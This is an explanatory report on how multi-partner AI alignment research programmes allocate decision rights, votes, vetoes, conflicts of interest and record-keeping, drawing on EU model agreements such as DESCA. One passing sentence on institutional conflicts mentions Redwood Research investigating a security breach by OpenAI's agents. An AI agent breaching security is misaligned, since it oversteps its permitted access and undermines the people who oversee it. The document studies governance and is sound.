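# Governance charters for multi-partner AI research programmes: decision rights, oversight and conflicts of interest

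## What a research consortium and its governance charter are

A research consortium is a group of organisations that fund or carry out research under a shared agreement. One example is the Alignment Project, which funds research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with backers including the AI company Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the fund to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

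A governance charter is the document, or more often the set of documents, that defines such a programme's purpose, bodies, decision rules, oversight and exit terms. These documents may not be called charters. A charter mainly assigns decision rights, which are the authority to make particular decisions, such as choosing a topic or releasing a result.

### Why partners pool resources, and what goes wrong

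Alignment research needs things that no single organisation has. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its grant to the fund, that AI developers are uniquely placed to do work that depends on the most advanced models and on large amounts of computing power, which outsiders often cannot get. It also argued that outside teams test different assumptions and follow theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans, and that developers have no advantage in many kinds of inquiry. The government institute already had a procedure for inviting and reviewing proposals.

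Partners make much of their contribution in kind, as computing credits, data, model access or staff time instead of money. The British government announced one example, the AI Biosecurity Lab, in October 2026. *Great Britain*, a government text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists £100 million of public money, £100 million from OpenAI in computing and model credits and access to its models, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, access and technical help. Up to two thirds of the announced total would therefore come in kind from two companies. The lab is to be an independent non-profit, but further details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

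Pooling resources creates a control problem, because each partner pays for a part and has an interest in the whole. Cash in a common fund is no longer tied to the partner that gave it, but credits remain tied to their supplier because researchers can redeem them only there. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own product, Tinker, for safety research on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It also lists research directions the company finds promising. The company describes the list as deliberately non-exhaustive, but a project that has no use for Tinker gains nothing from the offer.

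Governments attach conditions too. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution of up to $1 million to the Alignment Project was specifically for Canadian research. None of this is improper, but if partners do not agree in advance on who makes which decisions, they will have to settle that later, when a particular project or finding is at stake and one partner may hold a resource the others cannot replace.

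### Funder, host, researcher, subject

A partner can hold one or more of four roles. The funder pays, in cash or in kind. The host supplies the premises, computers, models or data used in the work. The researcher does the work and writes it up. The subject is the organisation whose products or conduct the research examines.

OpenAI holds all four roles in its dealings with the UK AI Security Institute. It gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project and does its own alignment research, which the grant is meant to complement. It has also acted as host. In 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute and its American counterpart access to models, documentation, non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. OpenAI is also a subject, because the institute tests the most powerful AI models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain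 pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The grant fund and the testing are separate activities, but because they share an institute, a company that disliked a test report could in principle respond by reducing its next grant or the access it gives voluntarily.

A host has good reason to keep security details out of print, and a subject has reason to keep its weaknesses out. A company that is both can request a deletion on security grounds and benefit because it hides a weakness, and an outsider who sees only the request cannot tell which motive produced it. A charter that treats "industry partners" as a single category does not address this problem, because a safeguard that suits a funder, such as barring it from the selection panel, does not constrain a host that controls access.

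A sovereign partner, meaning a government, state agency or state-owned investor, can also combine roles. The UK institute pays for projects, helps applicants shape them and does its own research.

### The layers of paper

Five kinds of document make up a typical charter, and each binds different people.

| Layer | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law or mandate | A legislature or a minister | The public body that runs or funds the programme, and anyone who accepts its conditions of participation |
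| Agreement among funders | The funders | The funders, towards each other |
| Grant agreement | The funder and the recipients | Funder and recipients, towards each other |
| Consortium agreement | The partners in a research project | Those partners, towards each other |
| Terms of reference | The partners, or a body they appoint | The members of a committee |

Ministers can change the UK AI Security Institute's mandate without the co-funders' consent, because the institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When ministers gave it a stronger focus on security, the government said the institute's work would not change, and announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release.

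The European Union has the fullest public texts for the other layers. ERA-LEARN's *Model Consortium Agreement for co-funded European Partnerships* (2023) is a template for national and regional funding bodies that run joint calls for proposals with EU money. ERA-LEARN, a support platform for such partnerships, calls it a consortium agreement because the funders form a consortium, but it functions as an agreement among funders. It does not govern the research projects they fund, whose members must sign their own consortium agreements before work starts.

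The grant agreement is between the funder and the recipients. The European Commission (2021) last revised its model agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in June 2026. Under that model, the recipients are jointly responsible for the technical work. If one fails to do its part, the others must find someone who will, with no increase in the maximum grant. One recipient, the coordinator, handles communication and payments between the funder and the rest.

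The recipients sign a consortium agreement among themselves, covering matters such as internal organisation, rights in results, liability and disputes. It is mandatory for every Horizon Europe project with more than one recipient, according to University College Dublin's guidance, *Consortium Agreements for EU Horizon Europe award (DESCA model)*, although the Commission endorses no particular template. The most common starting point is DESCA (2024), a model contract that describes itself as supplementary to the EU regulation and the grant agreement. Terms of reference may be annexed to the consortium agreement. NAPCORE-X (2026), a European project on transport data, attaches about ten pages of them, covering purpose, governance structure and procedures.

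A lower layer may add to a higher one but may not contradict it. The Commission's model grant agreement forbids any internal arrangement contrary to it and obliges recipients to notify the funder of a conflict of interests without delay. Partners who all agreed to keep such a conflict quiet would therefore still breach the grant agreement. Under ERA-LEARN's template, if the funder's grant agreement ends, the agreement beneath it ends too, apart from clauses on matters such as confidentiality and liability.

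The layers do not apply equally to every partner. BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) explains that an "associated partner" does project work without signing the EU grant agreement or receiving direct EU funding. A separate version of DESCA exists for such partners. The Commission requires the recipients to ensure that the duties on conflicts of interest, confidentiality, ethics and record-keeping also apply to associated partners. For a third party that only donates equipment, staff or services, the recipients must secure the auditors' rights, and the model agreement's clause on such donors requires nothing more of them. A company that gave computing credits to a European alignment project but did no research in it could therefore be audited, but would have no conflict-of-interest duty by this route. The recipients would still have to prevent the donation from compromising their own impartiality,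 but the arrangement as a whole is weak for AI research, where the donation may be the scarcest input.

### Seven decisions a charter must allocate

Whatever the documents' names, someone has to make the following decisions, roughly in this order.

1. Agenda. Which problems does the programme exist to work on, and which fall outside it?
2. Call text. How does the invitation to apply describe the topics, the eligible applicants and the criteria? ERA-LEARN's template assigns approval of this text both to the General Assembly of all partners and to a steering committee of the call's funders, an overlap that a working agreement would need to resolve.
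3. Selection. Who scores the proposals, and may anyone depart from the scores? In the same template independent experts rank the proposals and the funders must follow the ranking.
4. Access to models and data. Who receives which model, with how much of its internal workings open to inspection, for how long, and who may cut the access off?
5. Changes in mid-project. Who may alter the plan, move the budget, or admit and replace partners?
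6. Publication. Who may release a result, who sees it beforehand, and can anyone delay or alter it?
7. Termination. Who may end a project or decline to renew the programme, and what happens to people already at work? ERA-LEARN's template asks a departing funder to honour its commitments to researchers wherever possible.

The last decision is easy to overlook while money is coming in. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second Alignment Project round for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications had closed and a similar programme was unlikely to run in 2026.

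### Conflicts of interest, personal and institutional

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's or institution's other interests could sway a judgement made for the programme, whether or not anyone has acted badly. The Commission's model grant agreement lists "family, emotional life, political or national affinity, economic interest" among the possible causes. The definition therefore covers an official who favours the home country's laboratories as well as a scientist who owns shares.

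A personal conflict of interest belongs to an individual. The UK AI Security Institute lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, among the first 60 grantees. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment, and nothing in its account suggests that Bengio took part in the award. But when an adviser's own organisation applies, it is a standard case for recusal, in which the conflicted person withdraws from a discussion or vote.

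Informal ties are harder to classify. When the foundation Open Philanthropy published its case for a grant to OpenAI, it said that existing relationships between the two organisations' staff would help communication. It may well have been right, but the same relationships could also make a grant harder to refuse.

An institutional conflict of interest belongs to the organisation, so it remains whichever employee attends. Companies are the obvious example, but foundations can have one too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents. Stan also reported that the next wave of such funding depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies. A foundation whose funding depends on those listings gains when the industry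 under study does well, even if none of its staff owns shares.

Recusal cannot resolve this conflict because a funder remains the funder even when it recuses itself, so the remedy has to be structural. ERA-LEARN's template excludes any partner that may apply to a call from preparing, implementing and monitoring it, and from receiving the related information. Staff separation and barriers within the organisation reinforce these restrictions.

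### Agenda influence and result influence

A sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask (agenda influence) and what answers they report (result influence). It exerts agenda influence when its preferences determine which topics enter the call for proposals, which proposals win, or which experiments researchers can run with the available models. It exerts result influence when it has a finding removed, delays a paper until after a product launch, or withdraws model access because early results look bad.

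Result influence and agenda influence can each occur without the other. For example, a fund could pay for twenty honest studies of how neural networks represent concepts, and for none on whether its largest backer's released model meets the backer's published safety commitments. Every paper could be correct and uncensored. An outsider can look for result influence by comparing a study's plan and data with the published version, but this doesn't work for agenda influence, because the missing study was never proposed or never funded. Detecting agenda influence requires an audit trail of the earlier decisions (records of who decided what, when, on what grounds and with which interests declared), including the topics that the programme dropped.

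OpenAI stated that its grant neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, and that it paid for more projects from a pool that reviewers had already vetted. If that is accurate, the money came too late to shape the first call. The statement covers only that round and does not bind the company in others. Staff at the public institute also worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before the full review. This probably improved the proposals, but it also let the institute affect what the projects became.

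Influencing the research agenda is not misconduct in itself. Every funder chooses which questions to fund, and ministers who spend public money have a better claim than most to do so. Influence becomes a problem when a partner steers the agenda away from research on itself, or when outsiders cannot see who influenced the agenda.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether a charter restrains either sort of influence is an empirical question that no single method can settle. Agreement texts show who holds a power on paper, even if nobody has used it yet. The published terms of AI programmes show what funders are willing to disclose, and unpublished rules may also exist. Economic models can be used to predict when a sponsor would want control and when a researcher would give it up, if their assumptions hold. Statistical studies can compare many sponsored and unsponsored projects,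 but sponsors choose whom to fund, so a difference in topics may predate the money. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning a gift, a disclosure or a review procedure at random, usually in settings much smaller than a multi-year consortium. Case reports can follow one decision from first request to final paper. They tend to be written because something went wrong, so they are useful for learning how a safeguard fails but are poor evidence of how often it does.

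## Model agreements: who decides, by what vote, and who can block

DESCA is the usual starting point for consortium agreements, so partners in an EU-funded project who never discuss voting will probably end up voting by its rules. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) pairs the legal text with notes in which the drafters often explain their rules. The drafters come mostly from research organisations. The Czech Academy of Sciences' *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated* (2026) lists among them LERU, a league of research universities, and EARTO, an association of research and technology organisations. Two German research bodies, Fraunhofer and the Helmholtz Association, coordinate the group.

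DESCA version 2.0 dates from February 2024 and version 2.1 from March 2026. BayFOR's list of the main changes in 2.1 covers alignment with the version for associated partners, a new subsection on claims against "auxiliary persons", recent changes in Belgian law and clearer explanations. The new subsection probably responds to a Belgian reform that took effect in January 2025, since DESCA contracts are under Belgian law by default. Osborne Clarke's *Belgium's new Civil Code introduces new extracontractual liability for auxiliary persons* (2024) explains that the reform ended the near-immunity of people such as directors and employees. The Czech Academy of Sciences also mentions a change to how partners reallocate the budget at the end of a project. Neither notice mentions voting or vetoes, but both are short, so partners who adopt 2.1 should compare its governance clauses with those of 2.0.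 The 2.0 clauses set the following rules.

### The assembly, the coordinator and the board

In small and medium-sized projects, the General Assembly makes the decisions. Each partner sends one representative, who has one vote regardless of the partner's size or budget. The contract treats every representative as authorised to decide, so a university cannot easily disown a vote by claiming its delegate lacked permission. The drafters advise partners to get internal approval once the agenda arrives.

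The template keeps a list of reserved matters for the assembly:

- changes to the work plan and the division of the budget
- the entry and withdrawal of partners
- the finding that a partner is in breach, and what follows from it
- proposals to replace the coordinator, or to suspend or end the project
- appointments to an external advisory board, if there is one

On some of these matters the assembly can only propose, because the funder decides. Changing the text of the contract requires a written agreement signed by every partner, except on the listed matters.

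Under an EU "lump sum" grant, which pays a fixed sum for each completed block of work, the assembly also votes on unfinished blocks. The partners decide what percentage of the block each of them completed and report that figure to the funder, so in effect they vote on one another's performance with money at stake. Luxinnovation's *DESCA Model Grant Agreement published* advises lump-sum projects in particular to consider modifying the template's rules on decision-making and financial management.

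The coordinator has one vote, like every other member, but it also chairs the assembly unless the members choose another chair. It prepares the agenda, proposes decisions, monitors whether partners meet their obligations and distributes the funder's money. Under DESCA, the coordinator may not enlarge its own tasks, or bind other partners except where the agreements expressly allow it. It can still influence the timing and wording of decisions through the tasks it already has.

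Large projects add an Executive Board, made up of the coordinator and representatives whom the assembly appoints. In lump-sum projects, work package leaders also sit on it. The board prepares the assembly's meetings and agenda, proposes decisions and carries them out. It also prepares the content and timing of press releases and joint publications. The assembly ranks above the board and can act on its own initiative, but it meets less often, so a partner without a board seat will usually see a question only after the board has framed it.

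An external advisory board is optional. Its members may attend the assembly by invitation but cannot vote, and they must accept confidentiality terms at least as strict as those that bind the partners. For large projects, one clause has the Executive Board appoint and steer the advisers, while another gives their appointment to the General Assembly. The partners choose their own advisers under either clause, so the board can supply expertise but should not count as an independent check.

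### Notice and agenda

DESCA requires that partners get notice of votes, so that they can prepare or arrange a veto. The agenda must mark every item that needs a decision, and the deadlines differ between the two governance modules. Where a cell in the table gives two figures, the first applies to ordinary meetings and the second to extraordinary ones.

| | General Assembly, small and medium projects | General Assembly, large projects | Executive Board, large projects |
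|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | At least every six months | At least once a year | Quarterly |
| Who can demand an extraordinary meeting | Any member | The Executive Board, or a third of the members | Any board member |
| Notice of the meeting | 14 / 7 days | 45 / 15 days | 14 / 7 days |
| Agenda goes out | 14 / 7 days before | 21 / 10 days before | 7 days before |
| Last day to add an item | 7 / 2 days before | 14 / 7 days before | 2 days before |

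In a nine-partner project, one worried partner can force a meeting under the simpler structure, but needs the support of two other partners or the board under the large-project structure. The large-project structure also allows members more time to prepare.

The members at a meeting can also add an item to its agenda if they all agree. The drafters advise against deciding such an item at that meeting and recommend a new meeting or a written vote.

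### Nine partners, four votes

A meeting of the assembly is valid if two thirds of the members attend or send a substitute or proxy, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast. In a consortium of nine partners, the quorum is therefore six, and if only six vote, four can bind all nine.

The consortium can also decide without meeting. The coordinator circulates a written proposal and allows at least ten days for replies. The proposal passes if 51% of all partners agree, which means five partners in a consortium of nine. A partner that doesn't reply has therefore in effect voted no, whereas one that misses a meeting is left out of the count.

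A written decision needs more support than one made at a meeting, and the drafters explain why in their notes. DESCA 2020, the earlier version, required two thirds of all partners to approve a written decision, or six out of nine. The drafters found this much more cumbersome than the meeting rule, under which fewer than half of the partners can suffice. They still wanted a higher threshold than at meetings, because replying to a written proposal is easier than attending a meeting and they wanted decisions to have a solid base of support. They chose 51% as a workable compromise. The notes do not defend the meeting rule at length. A reasonable defence is that absent partners had notice and could have sent a proxy, and that a project whose members often miss meetings still has to function.

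The drafters' figure of "less than 50 %" holds for a consortium of nine partners but not for every size, because fractions of a vote are rounded up. The table is for meetings where attendance exactly meets the quorum and everyone present votes.

| Partners | Quorum | Votes that carry a decision in a meeting | Share of all partners | Votes that carry a written decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
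| 7 | 5 | 4 | 57% | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 44% | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 50% | 7 |
| 15 | 10 | 7 | 47% | 8 |
| 30 | 20 | 14 | 47% | 16 |

A written vote is sometimes easier to win than a vote at a meeting. Suppose that five of the nine partners support a proposal and four oppose it. If all nine attend a meeting, the proposal fails because it needs six votes. If the coordinator circulates it in writing, it passes with five. DESCA allows "any decision" to be made either way, and the coordinator starts the written procedure. The coordinator can therefore determine the outcome of a closely divided vote by choosing the procedure. A charter could prevent this by letting any partner insist on a meeting before a written decision takes effect.

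The four opponents can delay the proposal by staying away, but they cannot defeat it that way. With only five members present there is no quorum, and the chair has to call a second meeting. If that also lacks a quorum, the chair calls an extraordinary meeting, which can decide however few attend, and the five supporters win by five votes to none. The delay is about three weeks under the simpler structure if the chair sends each notice immediately, and about two months in a large project. The opponents' better tactic is to attend and vote, which defeats the proposal unless the coordinator then seeks a decision in writing.

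Abstentions can reduce the number of votes needed even further. The threshold is a share of votes cast, and DESCA does not specify whether an abstention counts as one. If it does not, and three of six members abstain, a vote of two to one decides for all nine. A consortium can prevent this by adding a minimum, such as the support of half of all partners. DESCA invites such changes, although the one it suggests would lower the threshold to a simple majority, which a consortium might prefer depending on its size.

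### The veto and its deadlines

The veto makes such low thresholds tolerable. A partner may block a decision, or the relevant part of it, if it can show that the decision would severely affect its own work, time for performance, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or "other legitimate interests". A university can therefore stop four other partners from giving its tasks, and the salaries that go with them, to someone else.

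The deadline depends on how the decision arose:

- If the item was on the original agenda, a partner can veto only during the meeting.
- If someone added the item later, a partner can veto during the meeting or within 15 days of receiving the draft minutes.
- If the vote was in writing, a partner can veto within 15 days of receiving notice of the outcome.

The first deadline is the harshest because a partner that received the agenda and sent nobody loses its veto as well as its vote. In the nine-partner example, the three absent partners are bound by what the four decided. For a small university with one overworked grants officer, appointing a proxy is probably the most valuable step available under the governance section.

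The later deadlines have two problems. After a written vote, the decision becomes binding when the coordinator notifies the members, but DESCA does not expressly require the coordinator to wait until the 15 days have passed. In large projects, a partner without a seat on the Executive Board may veto the board's decisions within 15 days of receiving the draft minutes. But the chair has to send the drafts only to board members, and other partners receive the minutes after the board has accepted them. Sending the drafts to every partner would fix this second problem.

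The phrase "other legitimate interests" creates a larger difficulty for safety research. Suppose one of the nine partners is an AI company that supplies model access, and the assembly votes to test whether the company's released product meets its published safety commitments. Even after losing the vote, the company could argue that the test would severely affect its legitimate commercial interests. If the argument holds, the company exerts the strongest form of agenda influence by stopping the study before it starts.

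No body in the consortium rules on whether a partner has shown enough to justify a veto. The template obliges the partners to make every effort to resolve the dispute. If they fail, it goes to the procedure they chose at signature: mediation followed by arbitration or a court, arbitration alone, or the Brussels courts. Under the mediation option, 60 days may pass before arbitration or a lawsuit begins. A poorly justified veto can therefore delay work for months, which may be enough to block it in a short project. Deleting the phrase would leave universities and small institutes without protection for interests that the list does not name. It would be more precise to keep the phrase and add that embarrassment from an accurate finding is not a legitimate interest for this purpose.

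A government that belongs to the consortium and also controls export licences can stop a line of work without casting a vote or using a veto. The contract cannot require a partner to break mandatory national law. An optional clause also excuses a partner whose work stops because of export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. If the obstacle lasts more than six weeks after the partner reports it, the assembly decides whether others take over the tasks.

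### Breach, default and departure

A partner may vote on decisions about its own breach but may not veto them. The assembly first identifies the breach, and the coordinator, or another partner if the coordinator is in breach, then gives formal notice to remedy it within 30 days. If the breach is substantial and the partner does not or cannot remedy it, the assembly may declare the partner a defaulting party and end its participation. The partner loses its vote after that declaration.

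These decisions have no higher threshold than any others, so in the nine-partner example four votes could expel a member. The requirement of a substantial breach is a real safeguard, since the expelled partner can go to arbitration or court. But the coordinator may withhold a partner's payments as soon as the assembly identifies a breach, substantial or not, and the drafters note that poor work or poor reports may count as a breach. A research group that has fallen out with the majority over an unwelcome result could therefore have its payments withheld on the ground that its report was inadequate. Nothing suggests that this is common, but the possibility is a reason to ask for a higher threshold, or an outside opinion, before a safety project disciplines a member over the quality of its findings.

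A partner that wants to leave needs the assembly to approve its withdrawal and the terms. If it leaves with the others' consent, it keeps access to the results that existed when it left. A defaulting partner loses its access at once and must pay the reasonable extra cost of having others finish its tasks, up to a cap. Either way, the departing partner must keep giving the remaining partners access to what it owns, as if it had stayed to the end.

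The cap applies to each partner's liability generally, and the partners set it at once or twice that partner's share of the project's costs. If a company's share is small on paper because it provides model access instead of claiming a large budget, its cap is small too. The drafters recommend adjusting the cap for signatories that receive no EU funding. The cap does not apply to wilful acts or gross negligence, so a company that deliberately shut off a model mid-study might be liable for the full loss, if the others could prove its amount.

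### Who owns and may use what

Voting rights are of little use to a researcher who cannot use the materials. Under DESCA, a partner owns the results it produces. If several partners produce a result and nobody can separate their contributions, they own it jointly. The template offers two options for joint ownership. The first lets each owner use the result freely for non-commercial research and teaching, but any other use requires 45 days' notice and fair compensation to the other owners. The second lets each owner exploit and license the result as it sees fit, without asking or paying the other owners.

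DESCA gives a partner access to another's results only when they are "needed". For the partner's own project tasks, this means that the work would be impossible, significantly delayed or significantly more expensive without them, and access is free. For exploitation, which covers any use outside the project, it means that the partner's use of its own results would be technically or legally impossible without access. The partners choose whether access for exploitation is free or on fair and reasonable terms, but access for internal research and teaching is free in either case.

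A different rule, often the decisive one in AI research, covers a partner's "background", meaning what it brings into the project. The other partners have a right only to the background that the partner has listed in an attachment to the agreement. A partner can add to its list during the project by notifying the others in writing, but at signature it may declare that it has nothing they need. The drafters urge all partners to check what the others are listing "and (more importantly) not listing".

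An AI company's existing model would normally enter as background. If the attachment lists the model, the company cannot withdraw it or change the entry without the General Assembly's approval. As long as the attachment omits the model, the company can refuse access, and the assembly cannot create a right to it by vote. Even a listed model may arrive in a form that does not suit the work. DESCA's software rule gives no right to source code or to documentation in any particular form, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat a model's parameters as software. A team that wants to study a model's internal workings should therefore have the attachment specify the model, the version and the depth of access. The partners negotiate these terms before the assembly first meets, and the terms may settle more of the research agenda than any later vote.

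### What consortia make of the template

DESCA's drafters ask users to indicate clearly where they have departed from the text. A cover page that only names DESCA as the basis does not meet this request, because readers still have to find the changes themselves. Some consortia also start from more than one template. The *ECLIPSE Consortium Agreement* (2024), for a project on public procurement, cites both DESCA 2.0 and the first version for associated partners. The agreement had reached its own version 2.4.

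The agreement for NAPCORE-X, a transport-data project, shows how much a template can change before it becomes a contract. The February 2026 text is 112 pages long and includes a change log that begins with DESCA texts from 2014 and 2017. In July 2021 an editor revised the agreement of an earlier project, SOCRATES, accepting every unchallenged change and adding comments from Sweden, Denmark and Czechia. A month later the coordinator, BASt, merged that text and the parties' comments into the then-current DESCA template, so the partners inherited wording that another consortium had negotiated. The log also shows an asymmetry in drafting similar to the one in voting, since the coordinator controlled the text and a partner that did not respond to a draft lost the chance to object.

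The *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* (2026) and the *HARMONY Consortium Agreement* (2026) cite the 2025 template for associated partners as their basis, although DESCA 2.1 had already been released. That is a sensible choice where a project has associated partners, and BayFOR reports that 2.1 aligns with that template anyway. The HARMONY agreement is labelled version 2.0 of 25 June on its cover but version 1.0 of 4 June in the header inside. If the two versions differed on a voting threshold, partners in a dispute would first have to establish which one they had agreed to.

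Older templates also stay in circulation. The *Model Consortium Agreement* (2025), a page from the EU's IP Helpdesk, offered DESCA 2.0 for download in October 2025. A reader told that a programme "uses DESCA" therefore still needs to know the version, governance module, options and edits to understand how it makes decisions.

### When the partners are funders or states

ERA-LEARN's template for funders that run joint calls is based on DESCA. Researchers in a DESCA project vote mainly on how to carry out work that the funder has already approved, whereas funders in a joint call decide what others will be able to study. The funders can bargain more over the call text, which sets the topics, than over the selection of proposals, where the experts' ranking binds them.

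One vote per partner, DESCA's default, would also have a different effect among funders. An agency that put in €10 million would have the same vote as one that put in €500,000. A majority of small contributors could outvote the large agency on which topics to fund, even if they had supplied less than half of the money. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. Equal votes protect the smaller countries' say over the agenda, but they may also drive the largest contributor to earmark its money, as the Canadian contributor to the Alignment Project did. Earmarking removes that money from the other funders' control without a vote.

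Each member state has one vote in the Council of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, although the states' contributions differ greatly. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries acquire and run supercomputers, instead links votes to contributions. The EU recently amended EuroHPC's rules to cover large AI computing sites.

How votes are allocated affects whether small contributors can overrule a large one. Suppose nine states finance a computing centre and decisions need two thirds of the votes. One state pays 60% of the cost and the other eight pay 5% each. With one vote per state, six small states can outvote the large one while paying only 30% of the cost. With votes in proportion to payment, the eight small states together hold 40% and cannot pass a decision without the large one, which needs only two of them to reach 70%. Economists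 have indices that measure such power more exactly.

Equal votes prevent a rich member from buying control over a shared scientific direction. Weighted votes suit large purchases, because they protect the main payer, who bears most of the loss if the machine is a poor one. An AI safety programme has to make both kinds of decision, and it could weight the votes on buying and running computers while giving each member an equal vote on the research agenda. But the two are hard to keep separate, since whoever decides what the computers are for and who gets time on them also decides which experiments are possible.

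### How often anyone votes

None of these texts shows how often partners vote or use a veto. DESCA's Executive Board must seek consensus, and many consortia may settle nearly everything that way. The thresholds would still matter, because people bargain with the likely vote in mind. A coordinator who expects a company to veto a test of its product may never put the test on the agenda, and the minutes would then contain no record of the veto's effect. Actual votes are recorded, but under DESCA the coordinator keeps the minutes and the records of written votes for the partners, not the public. A researcher would need those records from many consortia to count vetoes, and would have to interview the people who dropped proposals to learn what they had been afraid to propose.

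## Rules on records, audit, publication and conflicts of interest

An outsider who wants to know how a programme reached a decision depends on what records the partners made, how long they kept them and whom they must show them to. Contracts and grant rules cover these points in detail for financial records, but only in part for records of decisions.

### From a vote to a binding record

Under DESCA, the chair of the General Assembly must send out draft minutes within 10 days of a meeting. Partners then have 15 days from receipt to object that the draft is inaccurate. If nobody objects, the minutes are accepted, and the decisions in them bind the partners only from that point. A decision made on 1 March may therefore not take effect until 26 March. These periods come from version 2.0, and BayFOR's summary of version 2.1 lists no change to minutes or publication.

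The clause has no procedure for handling objections. A partner that lost a vote could delay the decision by disputing how the minutes word it, although the rest of the minutes would take effect. A charter can limit the delay by naming two members who attended the meeting to settle any dispute over accuracy within a week.

DESCA describes the minutes as the "formal record of all decisions taken". The chair must record what the assembly decided, but has no express duty to record the reasons, the rejected options, the interests members declared or how each partner voted. After a written vote, the coordinator must keep a record of the votes and show it to any partner that asks. A written procedure can therefore provide better evidence of how each partner voted than a meeting does, but no better evidence of the partners' reasons.

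If the consortium has an external advisory board, the coordinator also writes that board's minutes and submits them to the assembly. Advisers who criticise the coordinator's handling of a project would be wise to insist on approving the minutes before the coordinator submits them.

The work plan is another weak point in the audit trail. Where a grant reimburses actual costs, the partners work to an internal "Consortium Plan", which the assembly can update without amending the grant agreement. DESCA acknowledges that the description in the grant agreement can then become outdated, and strongly advises partners to report such changes to the funder. Someone who has only the grant agreement may be reading about a test that the partners replaced a year ago. The charter should require the partners to keep every version of the plan, with the date and the decision that changed it.

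### Reports and proof of cost

The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, requires recipients to report deliverables, milestones and critical risks through an online portal as the work proceeds. They must also submit a periodic report, with technical and financial parts, within 60 days of the end of each reporting period. The funder bases payments on this report, but approving the report does not certify that its contents are complete or correct.

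The records needed to support the report depend on the type of grant. When recipients claim actual costs, they keep contracts, invoices and accounts that match the amounts claimed. Staff and their supervisors sign a declaration of hours every month, unless another reliable system records the time. Recipients of a lump-sum grant need no records of actual costs, but they must be able to prove that they did the work as described.

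Under DESCA, each partner writes internal progress reports for each block of work in place of the missing invoices. UKRO's *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement Adjusted for Lump Sum Projects* lists these reports among the template's main additions, along with advance payments that depend on performance. In smaller projects, the leaders of the work packages assess the reports, and a positive assessment releases the next instalment. The template's suggested schedule is 30% of the advance at the start and the rest in steps of 15%. The reports give a fuller record of what each team did than timesheets would. However, partners judge one another's work, as they do when the assembly votes on unfinished blocks, and an assessor may be a company whose product the team under review is testing.

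Each partner justifies its own costs to the funder. The coordinator checks only that the reports are consistent, and nobody inside the consortium audits the costs.

### How long the records last

European recipients must keep their records for five years after the final payment, or three years if the grant was €60,000 or less. The funder may start an audit up to two years after that payment. If an audit, investigation or lawsuit is under way when the record-keeping period ends, recipients must keep the records until it finishes.

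US federal rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Record retention requirements* (2026), require funding recipients to keep records for three years after submitting their final financial report. The funding agency, its inspector general and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, have a right of access to the records. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Records Retention Fact Sheet*, that right lasts as long as the records are kept, even beyond three years.

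Suppose a project ends on 31 December 2027 and everyone meets the deadlines exactly. Under the European rules, the final report is due by 29 February 2028 and the final payment by 29 May. The funder can open an audit until May 2030, and the partners must keep their records until May 2033. An American recipient that filed its final financial report on 29 February 2028 could discard its records at the end of February 2031. Someone asking in 2032 why the partners had dropped a line of tests could consult the European records, but the American ones might no longer exist. DESCA's clause on minutes requires the coordinator to keep copies but sets no retention period.

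A US agency cannot easily fix this by requiring grantees to keep decision records for ten years. With listed exceptions, federal rules forbid agencies and organisations that pass federal money on to others from imposing additional retention requirements. The partners can still agree to a longer period in their charter, as long as the lead university does not make it a condition of the federal money.

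Programme records are not necessarily public. Graduate School USA's *Record Management in Federal Award Administration* explains that the public has no automatic access to records of US awards and that disclosure follows the Freedom of Information Act. Under the European Commission's model, anything a party has marked in writing as sensitive stays confidential for at least five years after the final payment, unless an exception applies.

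### Financial audit and decision audit

Grant rules require financial audits, which check whether the recipients spent the money as agreed. They largely leave decision audits to the programme. A decision audit examines why the programme chose one project and dropped another, who took part and what interests they had.

Under EU grant rules, a recipient that requests €430,000 or more for its costs must supply a certificate from an independent external auditor with the final payment request. The threshold rises to €725,000 for organisations whose accounting systems have already passed a special audit. If a recipient doesn't supply the certificate, the funder caps its contribution to reflect the threshold. Below the threshold, the funder can still audit, using its own staff or an outside firm, and the recipient has 30 days to comment on the draft findings. The EU's anti-fraud office, public prosecutor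 and Court of Auditors have their own powers to investigate.

In the United States, the audit rules in eCFR's *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (2026) apply to organisations that spend more than a set amount of federal award money in a year. Auditors examine the accounts and check whether the organisation complied with the terms of its awards, but they do not assess whether the agency chose the right project.

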